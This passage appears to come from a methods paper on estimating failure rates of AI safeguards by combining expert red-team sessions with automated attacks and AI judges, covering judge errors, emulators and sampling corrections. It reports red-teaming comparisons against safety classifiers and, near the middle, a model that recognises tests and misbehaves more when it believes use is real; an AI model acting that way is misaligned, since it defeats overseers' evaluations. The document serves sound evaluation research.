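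If the cheap test scores near zero on every input, we can't tell from it which inputs are weak, and we can't estimate $\rho$ from the pilot. An adaptive automated attacker costs more per test, but its results are more likely to vary with the strength of the safeguard. It would also have produced the right result for the two defences mentioned above, which the fixed list got wrong.

### Few sessions and different testers

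The bound given earlier for unsuccessful random searches also applies to expert sessions that find nothing. If $n$ independent sessions find no failures, we can be 95% confident that the chance that a session finds a failure is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is about $3/n$ when $n$ is large. The bound is 26% after 10 such sessions and 9.5% after 30. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300, more than most expert campaigns have the budget for.

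The bound also assumes that sessions are independent, and sessions by the same person often aren't. Suppose three experts run ten sessions each and find nothing. If success depends entirely on whether the expert knows the right technique, the campaign has only three independent results, and the bound is 63% instead of 9.5%. The correct bound will usually be between the two.

Attackers vary widely in skill and effort. On Crucible, a public website, 41% of users never solved a challenge. The median user made 18 attempts, while the most active made 37,698. Paid experts presumably vary less than Crucible's users, but Nasr and colleagues note that human red-teamers differ in skill too.

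For example, suppose half of all experts succeed in 80% of sessions at some input and the other half in 20%, so the average success rate is 50%. Thirty sessions by 30 different experts estimate that average with a standard error of 9 percentage points. If three experts run ten sessions each, the standard error is 19 points, about the same as for seven sessions by seven different experts.

The tester can include this in the model by writing an expert's score as

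$$y = f_H(x) + v_j + \varepsilon,$$

where $v_j$ is the effect of expert $j$ and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise. In a Gaussian process, this means adding a covariance between any two sessions by the same person. (For yes-or-no results, $v_j$ goes on the hidden scale.) The model can only separate people from inputs if their assignments overlap. If one biologist runs all the biology sessions, a strong attacker and a weak safeguard look the same.

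### Errors by the judge

Automated tests have less trouble with sample size, but an AI judge can be wrong in the same direction thousands of times. Let $a$ be the share of real failures that the judge catches and $b$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts as failures. If the true rate is $p$, the measured rate is on average

$$m = a\,p + b\,(1-p).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail in 50% of attempts. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it makes more false alarms on the first and misses more failures on the second. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, so the second system looks safer even though only the judge's errors differ.

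False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures but flags 2% of harmless replies, the measured rate is 2.1% and about 96% of the flagged replies are harmless.

Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge flags 1% of replies from a system that never fails, a run of 100 attempts has a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Three such judges taking a majority vote would wrongly flag only 0.03% of replies if they made mistakes independently, but language models probably share many of their mistakes. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

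The order of the corrections matters too. The judge's errors are linear on the scale of raw rates, while repetition is linear on the log-log scale. So the tester should first correct the measured rate, using

$$p = \frac{m-b}{a-b},$$

and then convert the result from attempts to sessions. Estimating $a$ and $b$ takes human labels. For rare failures, even a small error in $b$ can swamp the answer, and it may be better to have people check every reply that the judge flags.

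A single correction is enough only if the judge errs equally often across all attack styles and systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They also suggest that attacks containing strings of nonsense may produce confused replies that judges count as successes. The tester may therefore need separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each combination of attack style and system.

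### Automated attackers that vary between runs

An automated attack can also succeed on one run and fail on the next. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured this by running four older language models 100 times each, with up to 25 steps per run, against the same deliberately vulnerable server. The target was an ordinary server with three weak services, so the study is only indirect evidence about attacks on AI systems.

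| Attacking model | Full success in 100 runs | Main reason for the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | Few failures |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | An outage at the provider cut 39 runs short |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 23 runs used up all their steps |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 52 runs stopped before attacking every service |

One run per model would be nearly useless for comparing them, because Gemini would beat GPT-4o-mini only 37% of the time and tie with it 54% of the time. Yet Erdem cites a survey in which studies of this kind typically made one to ten runs per model.

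The ranking is unreliable. All 61 Claude runs that the outage didn't interrupt succeeded, so excluding the interrupted runs would move Claude from second place to first. Erdem also mistakenly ran Claude at a more random setting than the other models, and the models run over the internet had access to less of their own history than the local one. An earlier draft of the paper counted the outage errors as refusals by Claude, which would have made a technical fault look like safe behavior.

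An outage also affects many runs at once, so averaging more runs from the same afternoon doesn't remove the error it causes. Testers should record technical faults separately from refusals, repeat the affected runs, and spread the remaining runs over several days.

### When two success rates are comparable

Expert and automated attack success rates may not be comparable even when a tester has enough runs and a good judge. Chouldechova and colleagues argued in January 2026 that comparing these rates means comparing the probabilities behind them, so those probabilities have to mean the same thing. In their medical analogy, nobody would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part.

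They set two conditions. First, comparing the underlying probabilities, as the tester has defined them, must support the claim. Second, the measured rates must be valid estimates of those probabilities, which requires suitable prompts and an accurate judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first condition compares two attack methods with published success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method had 392 tries per request, and the second had one. In their own test, they sent plain harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with highly random sampling and no special attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 tries, although the two studies used different judges. Much of the success credited to clever attacks may therefore come from repeated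 tries.

The prompts can fail the second condition. In that earlier study, between 31% and 52% of 160 supposedly harmful requests succeeded on the first try without any attack. Many were fairly innocent questions, such as how to use dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke the policy it targeted. An expert who knew the policy would have ignored or disputed the other nine, so an automated test built on such prompts would have a large discrepancy before any attack began.

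### Are experts the more accurate source?

The two-source model treats expert sessions as the high-fidelity source, but recent comparisons make this harder to justify. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system, called Anvil, with past participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. The targets were Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers, separate models that screen for dangerous content. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later technical post by Anthropic, gives more detail on Anvil. The table compares Anvil's results with those from Crucible.

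| Comparison | Measure | People | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible | Share of attempted challenges solved | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Biological weapons classifiers | Most severe break in each of 24 cases | Ahead in none | Ahead in 23, level in 1 |
| Cybersecurity safeguards | Valid breaks of a task on a given model | 2 of 22 | 24 of 24 |
| Leaks of hidden reasoning | Requests before the first substantial leak | About 102,200 | 435 |

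The Crucible comparison is the weakest because people chose whether to automate, and those who did may have been more skilled or determined. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer who had used automation, relying heavily on the number of requests. They initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Persistence alone could therefore produce a gap in success rates. If every attempt had a 2% chance of success, 18% of people who made ten attempts would succeed, compared with 87% of those who made 100.

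The automated group also included anyone who used both methods on a challenge. These people solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation, so including them did not create the gap. Their lower rate doesn't show that human involvement hurts, since people may have switched methods because the challenge was hard. A fair test would randomly assign people to work with or without automation and give both groups the same number of attempts.

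Anthropic's comparison is stronger because the automated system and the bounties used the same eight questions and the same three generations of classifiers. The automated system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. The 24 combinations of question and classifier are not independent, since each question appears three times, but the system did better overall on each of the eight questions. If each side had an even chance on each question, the system would win all eight about once in 256 tries.

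The comparison measured the severity of the best break, which rises with the number of attempts. 智东西 reports, however, that Anvil's breaks were also more severe on average for the same number of requests. Access is a more serious concern, because Anvil has a tool for probing the classifiers' scores and it isn't clear that the bounty participants could see those scores. Anthropic also built the system, ran the comparison and graded the results. The result shows that an automated attacker can beat a bounty on these classifiers, but not how much of the advantage came from better attacks and how much from better access.

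In the cybersecurity comparison, the human result depended heavily on the definition of success. Expert teams tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported breaks in 11, but Anthropic accepted only two. In the other nine, the experts had used a second model with weak safeguards or none to write or run the attack code, and Anthropic required the protected model to carry out every step itself. That rule is sensible for measuring what the safeguards prevent. But a real attacker could use a second model too, so someone estimating the danger to the public might prefer to count all 11.

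For leaks of hidden reasoning, the two request counts differ by a factor of 235, but each count is a single waiting time, and waiting times vary widely. If both sides had a constant chance of success per request, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of those chances would be about 6 to 9,000. Anvil was very probably more efficient, but the ratio is too uncertain to enter into a model as a known constant. The human side also sent about 2 million requests in total, far too many to type by hand, so the experts must have used scripts as well.

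People still found attack strategies that Anvil missed. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of human and Anvil attacks on the biological weapons classifiers into 54 strategies. Both people and Anvil used 30 of them, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. Anvil had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The strategies that only people used had a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil used. Anvil might therefore be the better starting point for finding the most severe break, but a list of weaknesses compiled without people would miss a third of the strategies.

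The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many strategies both people and Claude missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from two separate catches by multiplying the sizes of the catches and dividing by the number of animals in both. The same calculation here gives $48 \times 36 / 30$, or about 58 strategies, which leaves about four that nobody found. This is probably too low, because people and Claude are likely to think of the same obvious attacks.

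Results also depend on which people take part. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* describes an AI agent that attacked a large university's live network alongside human professionals. The agent did better than 90% of them and came second overall. It would look like a more accurate source than a typical participant but a less accurate one than the winner.

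The best standard would be what real attackers achieve, and Anthropic has some data on this for hidden reasoning. As it improved its classifiers, the share of fixed attacks that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, a factor of 79. Anvil needed about three times as many requests to get substantial leaks in half its sessions. In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning from Claude Opus 5 fell from 18.6% to 8.1%, a factor of 2.3.

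For Opus 5, the adaptive test was a much better guide to the size of the improvement than the fixed test. But on Fable 5.1, the rate in real traffic fell from 33.8% to zero, closer to the fixed test's result. This is only weak evidence, because Anthropic made other changes to its protections during the same period and the figures for Anvil come from Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

It would be safer to decide separately for each campaign and each goal whether experts or automated attackers are the more accurate source. If neither clearly is, the tester can treat them as sources without a fixed order, as in the graph model described earlier. The tester then has to define a quantity of interest other than "what experts would find".

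### Changes during the campaign

Even a well-defined rate can change before the campaign ends, because developers patch what testers find. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how US and UK government red-teamers tested several successive versions of the company's classifiers, before and after deployment. This is a good way to improve a safeguard, but the results come from different systems.

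The tester can add the model version to the description of each input and let the kernel give old results less weight. Suppose the failure scores of consecutive versions have a correlation of 0.7, and the prior and noise variances are both 1. A session on the current version reduces the variance of that version's failure score by 0.5. A session on the previous version reduces it by 0.245, and one from two versions back by 0.12.

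This assumes that the system changes unsystematically, but patches target the weaknesses that experts have just found. After a patch, the old results overstate failures at exactly those inputs, and the kernel spreads the error to similar ones. If the goal is to estimate a failure rate, the developer should freeze the version until the campaign ends. If the goal is to fix weaknesses as fast as possible, it makes sense to patch at once and retest the patched inputs.

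Testers also improve with practice. Suppose they succeed in 20% of sessions at the start of a campaign and 40% at the end, on a system that hasn't changed. If they test biology first and cybersecurity last, the cybersecurity safeguards will look twice as weak as the biology safeguards, even if both are equally strong. Mixing the order would prevent this, but active learning chooses the order based on earlier results. A simple way to check for this improvement is to repeat a few early tests near the end, with the same experts and the same version of the system.

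The automated source can change as well. With similar attack budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks and Anthropic's previous automated system completed 75. Anvil also tends to succeed more often when a stronger Claude model runs it, according to 智东西. When Anthropic turned on the attacking model's safeguards, they blocked 97% of its sessions. So a developer that upgrades its attacker or changes the attacker's settings has a new automated source, and needs new paired results to link it to the experts' results.

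A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* discusses evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 can often tell an evaluation from real use, even when it doesn't say so. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. The commentary predicts that later versions will recognise tests more often and say so less often.

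Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 5% of conversations it believes are real and 1% of those it believes are tests. If it recognises 90% of automated tests but only 30% of expert sessions, the measured failure rates will be 1.4% and 3.8%. The two-source model can estimate this difference as part of the discrepancy, but it can't recover the 5% rate in real use, because both sources are too low. More tests of either kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias. The problem is probably worse for tests of how an AI model behaves of its own accord than for attempts to get past a separate classifier, which screens content whether or not the AI model suspects a test.

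## Keeping the estimate sound when cheap tests mislead

Adding cheap tests can leave a tester worse off than using the expensive source alone. Mikkola and colleagues showed this by searching for the highest value of a standard test function with six inputs. Each run of the function used 1 unit of budget, and each run of a cheaper source used 0.2. When the cheaper source was a biased version of the same function, a multi-fidelity search found high values sooner than a search that used only the expensive source. They then replaced the cheaper source with an unrelated function. On average over 100 repeats, the multi-fidelity search never caught up with the expensive-only one, and it kept spending a large share of its runs on the unrelated source. They suspect that it used too much of its budget learning that the two functions were unrelated. Even when each run of the unrelated source used 0.8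 units, the search spent 82% of its budget there.

A tester can guard against this by keeping the emulator but restricting when it uses results from cheap tests. Alternatively, the tester can skip the emulator and use expert ratings of randomly chosen items to correct the cheap tests' scores.

### Conditions for accepting a cheap test

Mikkola and colleagues' own remedy runs a second Gaussian process alongside the multi-fidelity one. The second imitates a search that has only the expensive source. In each round, both propose a test. Let $x_E$ be the input that the expensive-only search would try next, and let $(x, s)$ be the input and source that the multi-fidelity search proposes. The method accepts the multi-fidelity proposal only if

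$$\sigma_{MF}(x_E) \le \kappa_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{I\big(f_s(x);\, f^*\big)}{c_s} \ge \kappa_2.$$

Here $\sigma_{MF}(x_E)$ is the multi-fidelity model's standard deviation for the expensive result at $x_E$, and $f^*$ is the expensive function's maximum. The first condition allows the method to skip the expensive run at $x_E$ only if the model already predicts its result with little uncertainty. The second requires the proposed test to give enough information about $f^*$ for its cost. If both hold, the method runs the proposed test and adds the predicted result at $x_E$ to the second Gaussian process's data as if it were real. Otherwise it runs the expensive source at $x_E$.

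The first condition would help in the earlier example of 100 unrelated inputs, where the information-per-cost rule spent the whole budget on automated tests. Automated tests alone cannot bring the standard deviation below 0.6 in that example, because the discrepancy has a variance of 0.36. With any $\kappa_1$ below 0.6, the method would therefore select an expert test.

Mikkola and colleagues also prove a "no harm" theorem. Suppose the budget pays for $m$ expensive runs and each input consists of $d$ numbers. With high probability, and with one extra expensive run, the protected search falls short of the expensive-only search by at most

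$$\varepsilon \max\big(m\,A\,d^{\,m+1},\; 2\big).$$

The factor $A$ is at least 1 and measures how much a small change in the data can move the next query. The tester picks $\varepsilon$, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means a smaller $\kappa_1$. For example, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with 90% probability requires a $\kappa_1$ of about 0.05.

The exponent makes this guarantee nearly useless for a real campaign. With two inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the permitted shortfall after two expert sessions is at least 1.6, even though the function's values only range from 0 to 1. Keeping the bound useful over 30 expert sessions would require $\kappa_1$ to be so small that the method would never accept an automated test. Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is useful only in the first rounds. The theorem also assumes the tester knows the kernel. If the emulator overestimates how closely automated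 results track expert ones, $\sigma_{MF}$ will be too small, and the first condition will accept tests it should refuse.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. With both thresholds at 0.1, the protected search performed nearly the same as the expensive-only search when the cheap source was irrelevant. When the cheap source was very good, one version of the protected search kept most of the benefit, but another did worse than its unprotected counterpart in the second half of the budget.

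One of the "unreliable" sources in these experiments was the exact negative of the expensive function. The kernel in the main experiments cannot represent a negative relationship, so it could make little use of this source. Kennedy and O'Hagan's linear model would predict the expensive function perfectly from the same source, with a slope of $-1$. It makes sense to fit a slope before deciding that a cheap source is useless.

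### How good a cheap source has to be

In *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024) studied when a cheap source helps. They measured its quality by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the expensive results that it explains, and its benefit by a discount on the budget. On three real problems in chemistry and materials science, the cheap source cost between 6.5% and 17% as much as the expensive one and had an $R^2$ of at least 0.88. The largest discounts were between 0.56 and 0.68. They then deliberately worsened one of these cheap sources, raising its relative cost from 17% to 50% and cutting its $R^2$ from 0.99 to 0.49. The discount fell from 0.56 to 0.07 with one family of selection rules and to $-1$ with another, meaning that the cheap source made the search worse.

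As a rough guide, they recommend a multi-fidelity search when the cheap source costs less than a tenth as much as the expensive one and has an $R^2$ above 0.8. Many automated tests would easily meet the cost condition, but the $R^2$ condition is demanding because it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. It is also hard to check in a small campaign. If 30 paired results have a correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval for $R^2$ runs from about 0.64 to 0.91.

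The threshold of 0.8 comes from searches for a single best design, and a lower value can be enough for a tester who wants an average failure rate. In the earlier example, where an automated test cost a thousandth as much as a session, a correlation of 0.5 ($R^2$ of 0.25) still cut the mean squared error of the average to 78%.

A cheap source may also improve during the campaign, for instance when the developer retrains an AI judge on new expert labels. *Beyond Static Bias* handles this case by adding a correction to each cheap estimate to allow for the judge's remaining error. The correction shrinks as the judge improves. Once the cheap estimate is statistically precise, the method checks whether a few more cheap queries would shrink the correction enough to be worthwhile, whereas an ordinary rule would switch to the expensive source. It never spends more on these extra queries than one expensive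 query would cost.

The main experiment with AI judges compared four prompts on a language task. An expensive check cost 500 times as much as a cheap one, and the budget was enough for 256 expensive checks. The method's average regret, the cost-weighted loss from testing prompts other than the best one, was 4,023, compared with 5,083 for a method that used only expensive checks. Two methods that used the cheap judge but switched as soon as its estimate was precise did no better than expensive checks alone, at 5,201 and 5,359. However, the researchers simulated the judge's improvement with a formula and gave every method that used the cheap judge a valid limit on the judge's error, which a red-teaming campaign does not have.

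### Correcting cheap scores with random expert ratings

The second kind of protection uses prediction-powered inference, which needs no limit on the cheap source's error. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to divide a budget using this approach.

Suppose the items are replies that automated attacks have drawn from a system, and the tester wants to know what share of them an expert would call failures. Let $H$ now stand for the expert's rating of an item and $G$ for its cheap score, for instance from an AI judge. The average rating splits into two parts:

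$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \mathbb{E}[H-G].$$

The tester can estimate the first part from a very large number of items because $G$ costs so little. The second part, the average error of the cheap score, needs an expert, but a random sample is enough. So the tester scores every item cheaply and sends each one to the expert with probability $q$. Let $\xi_i$ be 1 if item $i$ goes to the expert and 0 otherwise. The estimate from $n$ items is

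$$\hat\theta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[G_i + \frac{\xi_i}{q}\,(H_i - G_i)\Big].$$

As with the stopped tasks in PROBE, dividing by $q$ makes each rated item stand in for the unrated ones. Since $\xi_i/q$ is 1 on average, the bracket equals $H_i$ on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the judge is wrong about everything, but a bad judge makes it noisier.

To see how much noisier, rewrite the bracket as $H_i + (\xi_i/q - 1)(H_i - G_i)$. The second term averages zero whatever the item is, so the variances of the two terms simply add. Writing $M = \mathbb{E}[(H-G)^2]$ for the mean squared error of the cheap score, the variance of the estimate is

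$$\frac1n\Big[\mathrm{Var}(H) + M\Big(\frac1q - 1\Big)\Big].$$

A budget $B$ pays for $n = B/(c_L + q\,c_H)$ items. Substituting this and minimising over $q$ gives the best share to send to the expert:

$$q^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_L}{c_H}\cdot\frac{M}{\mathrm{Var}(H) - M}}.$$

If this comes out above 1, the cheap score is not worth using, and the expert should rate everything.

Suppose a cheap score costs a hundredth as much as an expert rating, and the budget would pay for 100 expert ratings. Suppose also that half the replies are failures, so $\mathrm{Var}(H) = 0.25$.

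| Mean squared error of the cheap score | Share sent to the expert | Items scored | Expert ratings | Variance compared with expert ratings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 1,667 | 83 | 29% |
| 0.10 | 8% | 1,091 | 89 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 476 | 95 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 100% | None | 100 | 100% |

With an error of 0.10, the tester gives up 11 expert ratings to score 1,091 replies and halves the variance. With an error of 0.20, the variance falls by only about 12%. These reductions match Chaudhuri and Willcox's formula for combining two sources if $M/\mathrm{Var}(H)$ replaces $1-\rho^2$.

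The exact share of items sent to the expert matters little unless it is much too small, so a tester who is unsure should send more. If the error is 0.10, sending 20% instead of 8% raises the variance from 50% to 55% of the expert-only figure. But if the error is 0.20 and the tester sends only 2%, the variance is 21% higher than with expert ratings alone.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to those of Claude 2.1. The method reached a root mean squared error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget needed when using the expensive rater alone. But the expensive rater was a majority vote of ten judgments by an AI model, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to imitate it. An AI judge will probably agree less closely with human experts than the smaller model did with the larger one. The method still gave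 consistent improvements on a task with real human labels, which involved checking whether cited documents support an answer.

The researchers set the share for GPT-4 and Claude using comparisons between other models. Without such data, the tester doesn't know $M$ at the start. For that case, the researchers had the expensive rater label the first 200 items and estimated $M$ from those labels, which made the gains smaller. This is practical for rating replies, since 200 expert ratings at five minutes each take about 17 hours, but 200 expert sessions would exceed most campaigns' budgets.

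### Sending doubtful items to the expert

Expert review is more useful on items where the automated score is likely to be wrong. Let $u(x)$ be the expected squared error of the automated score on items of kind $x$. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best probability of sending an item to the expert is proportional to $\sqrt{u(x)}$, up to a maximum of 1. The estimate stays unbiased if each observed error is weighted by $1/q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the probability of sending an item of kind $x$ to the expert.

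This can make a large difference when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of replies are failures, and a judge catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless replies. If the tester scores flagged replies 1 and the rest 0, the mean squared error is 0.021, more than twice the variance of the expert's ratings, so these scores are useless. Replacing them with the actual failure rates, 0.31 for flagged replies and 0.001 for the rest, lowers the error to 0.007. With costs as before, sending flagged and unflagged replies to the expert at the same rate cuts the estimate's variance to 82% of the expert-only figure. Sending 89% of the flagged replies and 6% of the others cuts it to 25%.

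The estimate can still mislead in a small campaign. With a budget worth 100 expert ratings, the expert would see about 63 unflagged replies. There is a 94% chance that none of them is a failure the judge missed, in which case the estimate is slightly too low. If the expert does find one, it adds about 1.5 percentage points to an estimate that should be 1%.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, tested a similar method on text classification. Active testing means choosing which items to label while measuring a model's error. They used a second language model, the surrogate, to predict where the tested model would be wrong, and drew items with probabilities proportional to the predicted error. From a pool of $N$ items, the $k$th of $K$ labels gets the weight

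$$v_k = 1 + \frac{N-K}{N-k}\left(\frac{1}{(N-k+1)\,q_k} - 1\right),$$

where $q_k$ is the chance of drawing that item at that step. Under uniform sampling every weight is 1. In a large pool, an item with twice the uniform chance gets a weight of about one half.

The estimate's error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with uniform sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters was good enough to guide the testing of a model with 70 billion. The researchers also tried the surrogate as an emulator, averaging its predictions over the whole pool without correction. This worked well for one model on one dataset but was otherwise much less accurate. However, the comparison put the emulator at a disadvantage because the surrogate stayed fixed after a few initial examples, whereas a Gaussian process would have learned from each new label.

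In one case, active testing did badly because some of the labels were wrong. The researchers checked the 45 items on which the tested model's predictions disagreed most strongly with the labels, and 75% of those labels were wrong. The problem disappeared once they removed the 136 items with the strongest disagreement. Experts rating replies will also make some mistakes, so a second expert should check cases where the first disagrees with a confident judge, particularly if the item has a large weight.

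### Gains from sampling and gains from correction

Cheap scores can improve an estimate by guiding which items people label or by correcting the result afterwards. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the two gains separately, using three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems with human labels. Their very simple reference method sorts the items into ten bins by automatic score, has people label the same share of each bin, and averages the human labels, weighting each bin by its size.

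When people labelled a quarter of the items, ignoring the scores gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than the reference method did on the preference data, and the difference was often larger on the question-answering systems. Once the items were binned by score, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, because the binning had already used most of the information in the scores. A correction fitted to the collected labels slightly increased the error in all eight preference comparisons.

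Liu and colleagues gave more human labels to the bins where the judge's confidence suggested those labels would vary most. This reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but increased it for the others, by as much as 71.7%. For the system with the largest increase, the judge was almost certain that the answers in the top bin were correct, so the method cut that bin's labels from 25 to 5. People accepted only 77% of the answers in that bin. In red-teaming, the corresponding mistake would be to take experts away from areas where the AI judge is confident that nothing is wrong.

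Proportional sampling also compared well with more elaborate methods. One published active method beat uniform sampling within its own procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat the binned reference for only four. But the bins should not be too small. With 100 labels for one of the preference datasets, five bins per task group worked better than ten, which left most bins with only two labels. A campaign with 30 expert ratings should probably use three or four bins.

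### Bias from choosing tests adaptively

All these estimates are unbiased only if the weights are right, and early results can change the weights unnoticed. Suppose a kind of input fails in 20% of sessions. The tester runs two sessions, then adds one more if both were clean or eight more if either found a failure. Averaging all the sessions gives 14% in expectation, not 20%, because eight more sessions dilute an early failure but only one dilutes a clean start. Averaging the early and later sessions separately, then combining the two averages with weights fixed in advance, removes the bias.

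Liu and colleagues measured this effect by spending about a fifth of the labels on a pilot and using its results to decide how many more labels to give each bin. When they pooled all the labels, the bias reached 1.8 percentage points, and the pilot-based allocation gave larger errors for all 19 systems than an allocation based only on automatic scores. Averaging the two allocations gave lower errors for 17 of the 19 systems, but the 95% confidence intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Averaging also helped in only one of the eight preference comparisons.

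A similar bias arises when a tester tries many attacks and reports the success rate of the best one. If 20 attacks each succeed on half of all requests, and the tester tries each on 25 requests, the best will appear to succeed on about 68%, but it would succeed on only 50% of new requests. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study this "winner's curse" when tuning prompts. Their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of candidates after the search, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of test items in two. It uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure performance.

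SIREN would need some adjustment for red-teaming. In its main experiments, the candidate with the highest score gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the one with the lowest, so the result is a weighted average across the shortlist. To learn how dangerous the strongest attack is, a tester needs weights that favour it much more. The tester could also choose one attack and measure it on new requests.

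### Estimates for subgroups and new versions

An overall rate can hide a weak area. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, apply the correction separately within each subgroup. Their method, LACE, starts from the average expert label in a subgroup, then adjusts for any difference between the cheap scores of the labelled items and those of all items in the subgroup. The size of the adjustment depends on how well the scores predict the labels there, so a judge's scores can affect the estimate much more in one subject than in another.

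If experts label a share $q$ of the items and the cheap scores explain a share $R^2$ of the variation in a subgroup, the precision improves by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-q)R^2}.$$

With a tenth of the items labelled, this factor is 1.8 for an $R^2$ of 0.5 and 5.3 for an $R^2$ of 0.9. Measured gains across eight benchmarks ranged from 2.7 to 11. Most of these benchmarks have clear right answers, and gains in red-teaming may well be smaller. The method also needs several expert labels in or near each subgroup. On a map with 112 kinds of input, 30 expert sessions would leave most kinds without any.

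A correction learned on one system may also be wrong for another. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calibrate a judge on a small trusted sample, then check on each new system whether the calibrated score is still right on average. They tested this on five systems, with GPT-5 as the trusted rater. The calibration from the first system worked for three others but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, where the trusted ratings were 0.31 lower than the calibrated scores. When the check fails like this, their method does not report a level. Without calibration, the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value in 50 repeats.

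An audit needs far more expert ratings to detect small errors than large ones. If the differences between expert and calibrated scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, about 13 ratings give an 80% chance of detecting an error of 0.31, but an error of 0.05 takes about 500. With 30 ratings, an audit would reliably detect only errors of 0.20 or more. A developer that audits its judge this way on each new version would catch a judge that has stopped working, but not one that has become slightly too lenient.

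### Choosing between an emulator and a random sample

The random sample's estimate stays unbiased whatever is wrong with the automated tests. A bad judge widens the confidence interval, which the tester can see in the data. But an emulator with a bad $\rho$ or an unsuitable kernel can give a narrow interval around the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues' ProEval was off by 30 percentage points for one model, and expert-quality grades on 20 randomly chosen problems would probably have exposed the error.

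However, the random sample needs a defined population of items and an expert who can rate any of them. Replies from automated attacks meet both conditions, but sampling them estimates only the share that an expert would call failures. That share can be close to zero while experts still break the system, because in a session they search for failures instead of rating existing replies. To estimate what experts would find, the tester has to sample sessions by listing the kinds of session, deciding how much each should count, drawing some at random and having experts run them. The estimate still excludes any attack that fits none of the listed kinds.

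The random sample also provides very little information about kinds of session it did not include. An emulator can predict failure rates for those from similar sessions and map weak areas, but its predictions are reliable only to the extent that similar inputs fail at similar rates. An emulator also suits a search for failures because it can be used to direct tests to weak areas, whereas random sessions would mostly go to areas where nothing is wrong.

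### Combining an emulator with random sessions

A tester can use the emulator's prediction as the cheap score. First, the testing team runs automated tests and some expert sessions, chosen by the information-per-cost rule, and fits the emulator. It then draws $n$ further kinds of session at random, with probabilities equal to their weights $\pi(x)$ in the average, and has experts run them. Let $y_i$ be 1 if session $i$ finds a failure and 0 otherwise, and let $\mu_H(x)$ be the predicted chance of a failure. The estimated average failure rate is

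$$\hat\theta = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\mu_H(x) + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i - \mu_H(x_i)\big].$$

The first term is the emulator's estimate and the second corrects it. If every prediction is 20 points too low, the second term adds those 20 points back, apart from sampling error. The sessions that the rule chose help fit the emulator but stay out of the correction, because they weren't chosen at random. The team can refit the emulator after each random session, as long as it records the prediction for a session before seeing the result. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow such updates in their general method, but they did not test it with a Gaussian process or with red-teamers.

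Even a perfect emulator may help only a little, since it can predict the chance of a failure but not the outcome of a single session. Suppose half of all sessions find a failure. With 30 random sessions and no emulator, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 9.1 percentage points. If the failure probability is 90% for half the kinds of session and 10% for the others, a perfect emulator reduces the standard error to 5.5 points. If the probabilities are 70% and 30%, the standard error falls only to 8.4 points.

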